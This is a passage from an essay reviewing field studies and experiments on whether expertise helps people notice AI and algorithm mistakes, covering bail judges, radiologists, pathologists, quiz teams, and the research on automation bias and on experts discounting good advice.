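Years of experience combine practice at a task with seniority, which usually brings wider responsibilities. In *Friend or Foe?*, Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2024) report a field study of medical chart coding, the job of turning patients' records into standard codes. They developed an AI system for a publicly traded Indian company, where practice and seniority tended to rise together because promotion depended mostly on length of service. They examined how the system's effects varied with how much coding employees had done and, separately, with their seniority.

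HRM Asia's *AI usage and experience differ across different groups of employee* reports that employees with more experience of the task benefited more from the AI system, while senior employees shied away from it. This supports the argument from experience only if "experience" means practice at the task rather than rank. However, the study looked at who benefited from AI, and people can benefit by working faster without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

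The difference between practice and seniority may also help explain the upside-down U among IT workers. Workers could benefit more from the tool as they gain practice, until promotion gives them more responsibility and makes them more cautious. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same curve appeared among workers at a single level.

### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

To test whether people can notice an algorithm's mistakes in real decisions, researchers need to know which advice was wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to have investigated.

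In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It uses official records about the children and adults involved, including criminal history and earlier contact with child-welfare services. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers had seen with the ones they should have seen. The workers' decisions had changed after the tool arrived, which suggests they took some account of it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

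This is good evidence that people can notice an algorithm's mistakes in real work, but weaker evidence that experience lets them do so, because the finding is about the workers as a group. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* emphasises that the workers could look up the correct information in the county's records. They had also heard the caller describe the situation. A new employee with the same information might have noticed many of the same errors.

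The fault also produced mistakes that were relatively easy to catch, because the workers had information that the tool lacked, as in the broken-leg case. They might have found it much harder to notice that the tool had given the right information too much or too little weight. A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool should have shown, often by only a small amount, and is not necessarily a wrong prediction about the child.

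### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. The algorithm also recommends release or detention, and the judge can override it. The law allows judges to consider only this risk, so a judge who overrides the algorithm because of a different view of the defendant is making a competing prediction.

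Angelova and colleagues compared the rate at which each judge's released defendants missed court or were arrested again with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Comparing judges' rates directly would be misleading, because a strict judge who releases few people will usually have a low rate. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but because the court assigns cases almost at random, the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released more people from similar groups of defendants.

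On average, overrides increased the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Only 10% of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining fifth or so had some ability to spot the algorithm's mistakes, but not enough to improve on it.

The judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as those who did not. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar backgrounds. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the court's data.

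The more successful judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require bail money. The less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also put too much weight on some facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

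These results are strong evidence that years on the job are not enough to teach people to spot an algorithm's mistakes. One likely reason is that bail judges get one-sided feedback. They may hear about it when someone they release commits a crime, but they can never find out whether someone they detained would have caused trouble. More years of such feedback could make judges more confident without improving their overrides.

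### Skill measured by tests

A test of skill might be a better guide than years of experience to who can judge AI advice. Inkpen and colleagues measured the skill of the 58 volunteers who looked for stalled blood vessels in clips of mouse brains. Each volunteer first judged 40 clips alone, and the researchers divided the volunteers into three groups by score. The volunteers later judged another 40 clips with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time. The override rates in the table are calculated from the researchers' reported results.

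| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Follows advice | Overrides wrong advice | Overrides right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill (16 people) | 51% | 67% | 74% | 36% | 23% |
| Medium skill (33 people) | 68% | 74% | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| High skill (9 people) | 88% | 88% | 73% | 80% | 9% |

The most and least skilled people followed the advice about equally often, but the most skilled were much better at choosing when to follow it. They were almost nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. That ratio must exceed 3 to improve on a system with 75% accuracy, and only this group's did. This seems to strongly support the claim that skilled people can notice an algorithm's mistakes.

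Yet the most skilled group was no more accurate with the advice than without it. Someone who is right 88% of the time and ignores the AI system will still agree with about 88% of its right answers and disagree with about 88% of its wrong ones, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The most skilled group's figures were 91% and 80%, so these people may not have been judging the advice at all. The result also doesn't support the idea that people who can notice mistakes gain more from the remaining advice, although nine people are too few to settle the question.

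Of the 33 people in the medium-skilled group, 20 became more accurate with the advice and 11 became less accurate. Their ability to use the advice depended on whether they were good at spotting the particular mistakes the system made. They could recognise false alarms more easily, and six of the eight people whose version of the system made mostly false alarms did better than the system alone. Only two of 12 did so with the version that made equal numbers of false alarms and missed stalls, and five of 13 did so with the version that missed more stalls.

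### Expert quiz players

*AI, Take the Wheel* shows more clearly how people used AI advice, because its experiment recorded their own answers before they saw any. The 23 participants, who formed nine teams, had competed in quizzes for between one and more than seven years, and several had appeared on national game shows. The AI systems used language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

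In one part of the game, teams agreed on an answer to each question and then saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence levels. When teams could have corrected a mistake by adopting a right AI answer, they failed to do so 3.9% of the time (under-reliance). When their first answer was right, they abandoned it for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time (over-reliance).

Both rates are low, but they include many easy decisions. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or was unsure of its answer, and then almost always adopted an AI answer. But teams that were confident in a wrong answer missed a right AI answer 16.9% of the time. Similarly, the over-reliance rate includes cases in which an AI system agreed with the team's right answer, which made that answer easy to keep. When neither system agreed, teams gave up their right answer in 12.9% of cases.

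Teams did worst when one AI system repeated their mistake and the other gave the right answer. They failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, although there were only 31 of them. Experts who can judge advice from one AI system can evidently still be misled when a second one agrees with their mistake.

Stronger players seemed to match their trust to the AI systems' reliability better than weaker players did. The researchers report a calibration gap, or mismatch between trust and reliability, of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill players, which supports the argument from experience. But when they compared whole teams, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Teams of medium ability best balanced over-reliance and under-reliance, while one of the strong teams relied on AI too little and one of the weak teams relied on it too much. This resembles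 the upside-down U among IT workers, but nine teams are too few to establish a pattern.

### Knowing the field and knowing the tool

An expert can judge AI advice by checking the answer against their knowledge of the field, or by estimating how likely it is to be right from their knowledge of the tool. The argument from experience is about knowledge of the field, but people often need both kinds of knowledge.

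People can quickly learn how much to rely on a tool overall, even if they know nothing about the field. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 people played an online game in which they drilled for imaginary oil. The oil was hidden in randomly generated places, so nobody could have expertise in the game. Some players got suggestions about where to drill from systems that differed in accuracy. They followed the more accurate systems more closely, probably because they saw after every attempt how much oil they had found. The study doesn't show that novices can tell which of a tool's suggestions are bad.

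People can also catch a tool's mistakes without understanding the tool. Of the 52 volunteers who judged blood vessels and answered a question about the AI system's errors, 33 thought it made as many false alarms as misses, which was true of only one of the three versions. The volunteers could still reject many of the false alarms because they could see the blood flowing.

The quiz tournament required both kinds of knowledge. In another part of the game, AI systems could answer questions on a team's behalf. The team had to decide whether to let them before seeing their answers, so it had to judge each system by its record. Players mostly went by recent accuracy, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by sometimes silencing their AI systems than they would have by never doing so. But only 9% of these decisions came at the best moment, and most came too late.

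Knowledge of the field was more useful when players could see the answers. The researchers looked at how teams revised their answers when the AI systems disagreed and a right answer was available. In about three quarters of these cases, teams used their own knowledge to choose, and they were right 91% of the time. They rarely went by an AI system's reputation or its stated confidence, and when they did, they were right 69% and 55% of the time, respectively.

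The teams also became better at choosing between AI systems that disagreed, picking the right answer 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. Each session lasted only about two hours, and the players could hardly have learned enough about the subjects of the questions in that time to explain this improvement. It probably came from learning about the systems and how to work with them.

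The difference between the two kinds of knowledge also helps explain the results for IT workers. The least experienced did not know enough to check the tool's suggestions, but they would have chosen the right runbook far more often if they had known that the top suggestion was right 90% of the time and followed it. The most experienced could often judge whether a runbook suited the problem, but after only an hour of training, they did not know how accurate the tool was or exactly what it would do.

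Practice at the specific task is therefore the experience most likely to help, if it comes with feedback that shows people when they and the tool were wrong. Seniority and years of service are poor substitutes, as the bail judges show. An expert who switches to a new AI system keeps their knowledge of the field but has to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses from scratch. Until they do, they have little more reason than a novice to trust advice they cannot check.

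## Why experts discount good advice

Many of the IT workers and bail judges overrode advice they would have done better to follow. In some experiments, people who knew more about a subject used good advice less than people who knew little, and got worse results. Researchers have offered four main explanations: experts can see their own reasons better than the adviser's, they overestimate their own accuracy, they expect blame if the advice causes harm, or they want to look competent. Experts can reply that they are right to discount advice because they know things the adviser doesn't.

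### Knowing more and doing worse

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, quizzed people on the rules of baseball, then asked them which of three players won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team ranking. The researchers also told them they would be right about 75% of the time if they always chose the player whose team finished highest.

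People who did badly on the quiz relied more on this rule and picked significantly more winners than people who did well, but the knowledgeable group was more confident. The rule used only the team's ranking. The knowledgeable group could also use other information, such as what they knew about the players, but they would have picked more winners if they had ignored most of what they knew.

A later experiment compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people from an online labour platform. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. Everyone then saw the same advice and could revise their answers,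 but some people read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

The lay group gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave advice much less weight than the lay group did (about 0.6 standard deviations less), with an average weight below 0.3. They discounted it heavily whichever source they had read about, so algorithm aversion alone doesn't explain the result. Practising lawyers have similarly given advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts.

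When the advice seemed to come from people, the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. When it seemed to come from an algorithm, the lay group did better, because the professionals relied on it less. But this comparison rests on only three events, and luck affected the results. The advice gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed on December 29, two days before the deadline. If they had come a few days later, the worst piece of advice would have been one of the best. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the professionals discounted advice than of how much accuracy people usually lose by doing so. The professionals were also older on average and almost all men, so their expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

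### Discounting without distrust

People can discount an AI system's advice without thinking badly of the system. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people who had invested in the stock market to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI system that argued for its own ranking, after which they ranked the companies again.

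The 88 people who rated themselves as advanced or expert investors moved an average of 0.96 points towards the AI's ranking, on a measure with a maximum of 4. The other 152 moved an average of 1.40 points. The more expert group also changed their rankings less often (39% against 52%). Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the more expert group reported feeling significantly less influenced.

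Yet they gave the AI significantly more moral trust, rating it more ethical and sincere (5.46 out of 7, against 4.75). The two groups hardly differed on whether its ranking was right, so an expert can evidently think an adviser is honest without thinking it knows better.

This experiment doesn't show that the experts made a mistake. The three companies were comparably good investments, and the researchers set the AI's ranking in advance by working through all six possible orders. Moving towards the AI's ranking was therefore no more likely to improve a decision than to make it worse.

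### Access to one's own reasons

People know why they reached their own conclusion but often see only the adviser's answer. This could lead them to discount advice from people and machines alike, as the national security professionals did. The effect might be stronger in experts, who can usually think of more reasons for their view.

Statistical advice makes the imbalance worse. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) discusses a decision aid that gives the correct diagnosis 87% of the time, compared with 74% for a doctor alone. The doctor has specific reasons for a diagnosis of this patient, but only a percentage in favour of the aid. That percentage doesn't show whether this is one of the cases in which the aid is right and the doctor is wrong.

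But people also favour their own judgment before they have any reasons for it. In a companion to the national security experiment, 403 people from the general public chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose an algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. They chose before seeing the information for the task, so they could not have been comparing reasons.

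If missing reasons were the main problem, explanations should help people use advice well. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave some participants explanations of an AI system's answers to logic questions and found no clear improvement in appropriate reliance. In the used-car experiment, people who saw more detailed advice followed it more, even when it was wrong. Poor explanations could account for both results. Neither experiment tested experts, who might be better at checking an AI system's reasons.

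### Overconfidence

An expert who overestimates their own accuracy will give advice too little weight, even if they judge the adviser correctly. In the house-price example, an expert who is as accurate as the AI system should give its advice a weight of 0.5. If they believed their typical error was half its real size, they would give the advice a weight of only 0.2.

One wrong answer cannot show that someone is overconfident. A general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged the odds correctly, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore collect many predictions made with 70% confidence and check whether about 70% of them come true.

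The baseball experiment fits this explanation, since the knowledgeable group was both more confident and less accurate. In another study that Sieck and Arkes describe, professional financial analysts who were more confident in their forecasting relied less on a decision aid. But high confidence and low reliance could go together for other reasons. For example, someone might reject an aid out of pride and justify this by claiming to be accurate.

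Sieck and Arkes tried to settle the question by changing people's confidence. Their participants read five facts about a person and judged whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could also check the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

In the first two experiments, feedback did not reduce this overconfidence. The third gave participants stronger feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Their overconfidence fell, they relied more on the equation, and their judgments improved. This is good evidence that overconfidence can cause people to neglect advice. However, the first experiment's 114 participants were psychology students, and the task required no professional skill.

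He and colleagues also found that people who overestimated their performance relied too little on AI advice. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, but their improvement in appropriate reliance was not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial. He and colleagues suggest that some of them felt superior to the AI after learning how well they had done.

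Expertise does not always lead to overconfidence. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who performed poorly were especially likely to overestimate themselves. Sieck and Arkes describe a study of bridge players in which experts judged their chances of making a contract very accurately, but less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players find out within minutes whether they were right, while national security analysts may wait years.

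### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

To use advice well, people also have to judge how much of it is new to them. The standard method is Bayesian updating. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI system then gives a result that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If this evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, the calculation is

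new odds = own odds × 9 = 9 to 4

The probability rises to 69%. A radiologist who underweights the prediction and multiplies the odds by only 3 would reach 43%, which might be too low to justify treatment.

But the radiologist and the AI system may be reacting to the same shadow on the scan. The radiologist's 20% already takes that shadow into account, so multiplying the odds by 9 would count it twice. If, among patients with the same radiologist's findings, the AI's result is only three times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, 43% is the right answer. So the same small revision can be a mistake in one case and correct in another.

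*Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied how professional radiologists combined AI predictions with their own information. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the study found that radiologists departed from Bayesian updating in two ways. They gave the predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and they did not account for the overlap between the predictions and what they already knew.

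Ignoring the overlap makes people adjust too much toward the AI's prediction, while underweighting the prediction makes them adjust too little. These errors can cancel out in some cases, but a radiologist who makes both will still adjust too much when the AI repeats what they have seen and too little when it adds something new. The errors were serious enough that access to AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

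*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found automation neglect. In both studies, people updated their beliefs in the right direction after receiving advice, but kept giving weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. These results describe how people process evidence, but don't establish whether a radiologist underweights a prediction because of overconfidence, caution or something else.

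### Blame for harm

Professionals may also discount advice because they will have to answer for the result, as the experienced IT workers said in interviews.

Fear of blame can make it rational for a professional to reject advice that is probably right. Suppose that when an AI system and a doctor disagree, the AI is right 75% of the time and the doctor is right the other 25%. Overriding the AI then leads to a mistake three times as often as following it. But if the doctor expects more than three times as much blame for a mistake made by following the AI as for one made by overriding it, overriding is safer for the doctor. It is still worse for patients if both kinds of mistake harm them equally.

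Fear of blame can also make experts rely more on advice. A hospital might excuse a doctor who made a mistake by following approved software but punish one who made a mistake by overriding it. Accountability therefore explains under-reliance only where experts expect more blame for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice.

Sieck and Arkes cite a case in which this may have happened. Researchers had developed an accurate aid for predicting acute heart disease, to reduce unnecessary admissions to coronary care. When its use became voluntary in the same emergency room, doctors used it for only 2.8% of patients. A doctor who sends home someone with a failing heart will probably face worse consequences than one who admits a healthy person. But the aid also required seven pieces of information, so some doctors may have found it too much work. Effort could matter even with simpler tools.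 Wolczynski and colleagues attribute self-rated experts' declining acceptance of AI advice to the burden of repeatedly weighing it.

Blame cannot explain the results for baseball or national security. A wrong answer in those experiments harmed nobody, and accurate forecasts gave the national security professionals more chances to win a prize.

### Looking competent

Weitzner uses a mathematical model to show how concern for reputation could lead a low-skilled worker to override advice they know they should follow. In the model, a worker sees an algorithm's forecast of a yes-or-no outcome and then makes their own. High-skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and low-skilled workers are less accurate. Workers know their own skill level, but their manager does not. The manager sees both forecasts and the outcome, then estimates how likely the worker is to be high-skilled. The worker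 wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

The firm would get the best forecasts if only high-skilled workers overrode the algorithm. But then any override would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the forecast was wrong, so low-skilled workers would have an incentive to override it too.

As low-skilled workers override the algorithm more often, an override becomes weaker evidence of skill. Weitzner shows that the model has an equilibrium in which high-skilled workers always report their own view and low-skilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their behavior.

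For example, suppose the two kinds of worker are equally common, high-skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 80% and low-skilled workers 60%, and their errors are unrelated. When a low-skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the algorithm is right about 73% of the time. Solving the model with these numbers shows that low-skilled workers still override it in about 55% of disagreements. As a result, they are right about 69% of the time, compared with 80% if they always followed the algorithm. Across both kinds, workers are right about 79.5% of the time, slightly less often than the algorithm alone. If everyone did what was best for the firm, they would be right 85% of the time.

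In this model, real experts are right to override the algorithm, and only people who want to pass for experts wrongly discount its advice. The model could explain why professionals keep overriding a system that has become more accurate than they are, but not why knowledgeable baseball fans did worse than other people, because the fans had no manager to impress.

Some evidence suggests that people do judge professionals this way. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, cites research in which physicians read descriptions of other physicians and thought those who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

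The effect of reputation is hard to measure in ordinary work because people who are more visible often also face other pressures. Judges, for example, use algorithmic recommendations differently under greater public scrutiny, but this scrutiny tends to come when they are seeking re-election. Almog therefore ran a field experiment that varied only how visible people's reliance on AI was.

Almog hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. They chose from 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch if it differed from their answer. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would later score them, and 30% would get an offer of further work at double the pay.

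The specialist would see only how accurate the final answers were for about a third of the workers, and for the rest would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate the workers would be at the same AI-assisted task.

| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
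| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% (not a significant difference) |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The workers also became no better at choosing when to switch. Almog calculated that the private group would have lost about as much accuracy if they had rejected the same extra share of recommendations at random.

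To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose one quality to emphasise in their public feedback. When workers expected the feedback to say whether they had used AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% when it was not going to mention their use of AI. Reassuring some workers that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform had no effect.

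Their fears had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to score other workers, and based part of their pay on the future accuracy of someone they were likely to have scored highly. The scorers added one point for each percentage point of accuracy, but still took off about a third of a point for each extra percentage point of reliance on AI.

The experiment is strong evidence that concern for reputation can cause under-reliance, but reputation was not the main cause here. Workers could have reached 85% by always following the AI. Even in private they fell almost six points short, and visibility widened the gap by less than three more. Experts may have more of a reputation to protect than novices, but there was no sign that they respond more strongly, since the effect was about the same at every level of experience on the platform.

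### When discounting is rational

Experts are sometimes right to rely less on AI advice because they have information that the system lacks, but having such information is not enough. It seems to have justified low reliance for the few bail judges who beat the algorithm. Most of the judges had extra information too, as did the knowledgeable baseball fans, and they would still have done better to follow the advice.

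Experts might defend discounting AI advice by saying that they answer for errors and the AI system doesn't. If some errors do more harm than others, as missed cancers do, this can justify discounting advice in one direction, but an expert who discounts it in both directions needs another justification. If the expert's concern is that people will blame them more for following a machine than for trusting their own judgment, discounting protects the expert at the expense of the person the decision affects.

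Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one condition at a time, because each predicts that a different change would make experts rely more on good advice.

| Reason for discounting | Change that should increase reliance |
|---|---|
| The expert has information that the AI lacks | The AI system receives the same information |
| The expert cannot see the AI's reasons | The AI system gives reasons that the expert can check |
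| The expert is overconfident | The expert learns how accurate their own past judgments were |
| The expert fears blame | The institution takes responsibility for errors made by following the advice |
| The expert wants to look competent | Nobody else can see whether the expert followed the advice |

These tests would need a record of the expert's first judgment and confidence, the advice, the final decision and the right answer. The right answer must not depend on what the expert decided, which is often the hardest requirement to meet, as with detained defendants.

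*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) uses follow-up scans to examine how radiologists worked with an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). The scans were more likely to support radiologists who had diagnosed a clot when the AI had found none than those who had rejected a clot that the AI had flagged. This suggests that the radiologists had more to add when the AI found no clot, and that they may have been too ready to dismiss its positive findings.

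Follow-up scans are an imperfect test, because doctors don't order them at random and a clot can disappear between scans. A hospital could get better evidence by asking independent specialists to reread a random sample of the disagreements without telling them what the radiologist or the AI concluded.

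## When experts follow wrong advice

Experts who discount good advice can still follow bad advice. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes a simulation in which pilots faced an engine emergency. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots who used it complied, although their instruments contradicted it. Only 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

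### Omission and commission errors

An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might skim a mammogram because the software tagged it "normal", and so miss a cancer. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might refer a healthy woman because of a false alert, even though an earlier scan would have explained the shadow.

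People also miss problems when they work without automation, so researchers need a comparison group to tell how many omissions a system causes. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not, so they should have ignored the aid whenever it conflicted with them. On average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

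Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. We therefore cannot conclude that people would do better without a system just because it causes new mistakes.

### Saved effort and excess trust

Researchers have two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people accept the system's output without checking it because checking takes effort and the system is usually right. The other is that people trust the system more than its reliability warrants and believe it over other evidence.

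The students in Skitka's study thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94%. They followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy, which fits the first explanation better. But trust seems to matter more when the contrary evidence is easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a computer that contradicted information in front of them. When the information was harder to get, this belief predicted little, and attention and effort mattered more.

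People can also keep trusting a system after they learn that it is unreliable. In another experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but an explanation of why it might make errors increased their trust in it.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak bias, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In strong bias, the person has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway.

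Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no software. Students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown them the advice was wrong.

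A case from the 2003 Iraq War looks more like strong bias. The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong, but still acted on its classification of the aircraft as threats.

A person shows neither kind of bias if they had no realistic chance of using the contrary evidence. An analyst with only a few seconds per case may make the same mistake as a careless one, but whoever set the workload is at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role calls for could recognise that it conflicts with the advice. So an expert's mistake can count as bias when a layperson's identical mistake would not, because the layperson could not have recognised the warning signs.

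Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as deference, which means adopting someone else's judgment because it is theirs rather than for the reasons behind it. They object to strong bias on separate moral grounds.

### Pathologists who changed their minds

Their main example of strong bias comes from an experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked the experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's prediction. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

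In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good when it changed their minds. But it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

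Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates. The chance that an expert will follow a given piece of wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

One objection is that these experts may have deferred rationally. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate, and who has seen the AI do well before, has good reason to prefer its answer. If that answer turns out to be wrong, the pathologist was unlucky rather than biased. Strong bias would then require following the system while confident that it is wrong, and a sceptic may doubt that many people do this.

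Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, however confident the user is. They also argue that being unsure doesn't always make it reasonable to defer. They imagine a loan officer assessing an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident, and an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data included too few people with irregular work, yet defers to it because it is usually accurate.

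The loan officer example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to think the system's general record is a poor guide to this case, much like someone who knows about the broken leg. The first part of the reply is weaker because Jovchevski and colleagues judge whether trust was excessive by whether the resulting decisions were correct, and someone with good reasons for following advice will still sometimes be wrong. A person's confidence also matters if it reflects how accurate they are compared with the system.

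The pathology experiment cannot show whether experts knowingly set aside their own judgment because of the AI's advice. After two weeks, they may not have remembered their first estimates. Pathologists also vary a lot in these estimates, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 67 changes, both good and bad, might have happened anyway.

A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite provides better evidence that strong bias exists. Players looked at another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was "very likely" to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Uncertainty doesn't explain this well, since these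 players had just stated a firm view. But the game tested how people judge strangers, so it may be weak evidence about professionals at work.

Trainee doctors have also followed wrong AI advice when reading breast images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, they saw a wrong risk estimate from a language model, then rated how suspicious each image was on the standard BI-RADS scale and chose what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

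### Wrong advice at different levels of expertise

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each diagnosed eight cases, with advice that was right in six and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

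Expertise helped, but 27.5% of the radiologists still gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, compared with 41.7% of the other physicians. Among the radiologists, 28.3% got both cases right, compared with 17.3% of the others.

These figures overstate how many people the advice misled, because they include people who would have been wrong anyway, and nobody diagnosed the cases unaided for comparison. A physician who would get such cases wrong half the time without advice has a one in four chance of missing both. Some of the cases were hard, with problems behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook them. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than unaided, which suggests that wrong advice does cause harm.

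The radiologists in Gaube's experiment gave lower quality ratings to advice that seemed to come from an AI, but they were no less accurate with it and no less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They also rated wrong advice down much more than the other physicians did. Yet they often did not reject advice when they doubted the adviser, or even when they doubted the advice itself.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists at three levels of experience read 50 mammograms, with suggested BI-RADS ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that each group's accuracy applies to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions among those 40.

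| Experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 71% |

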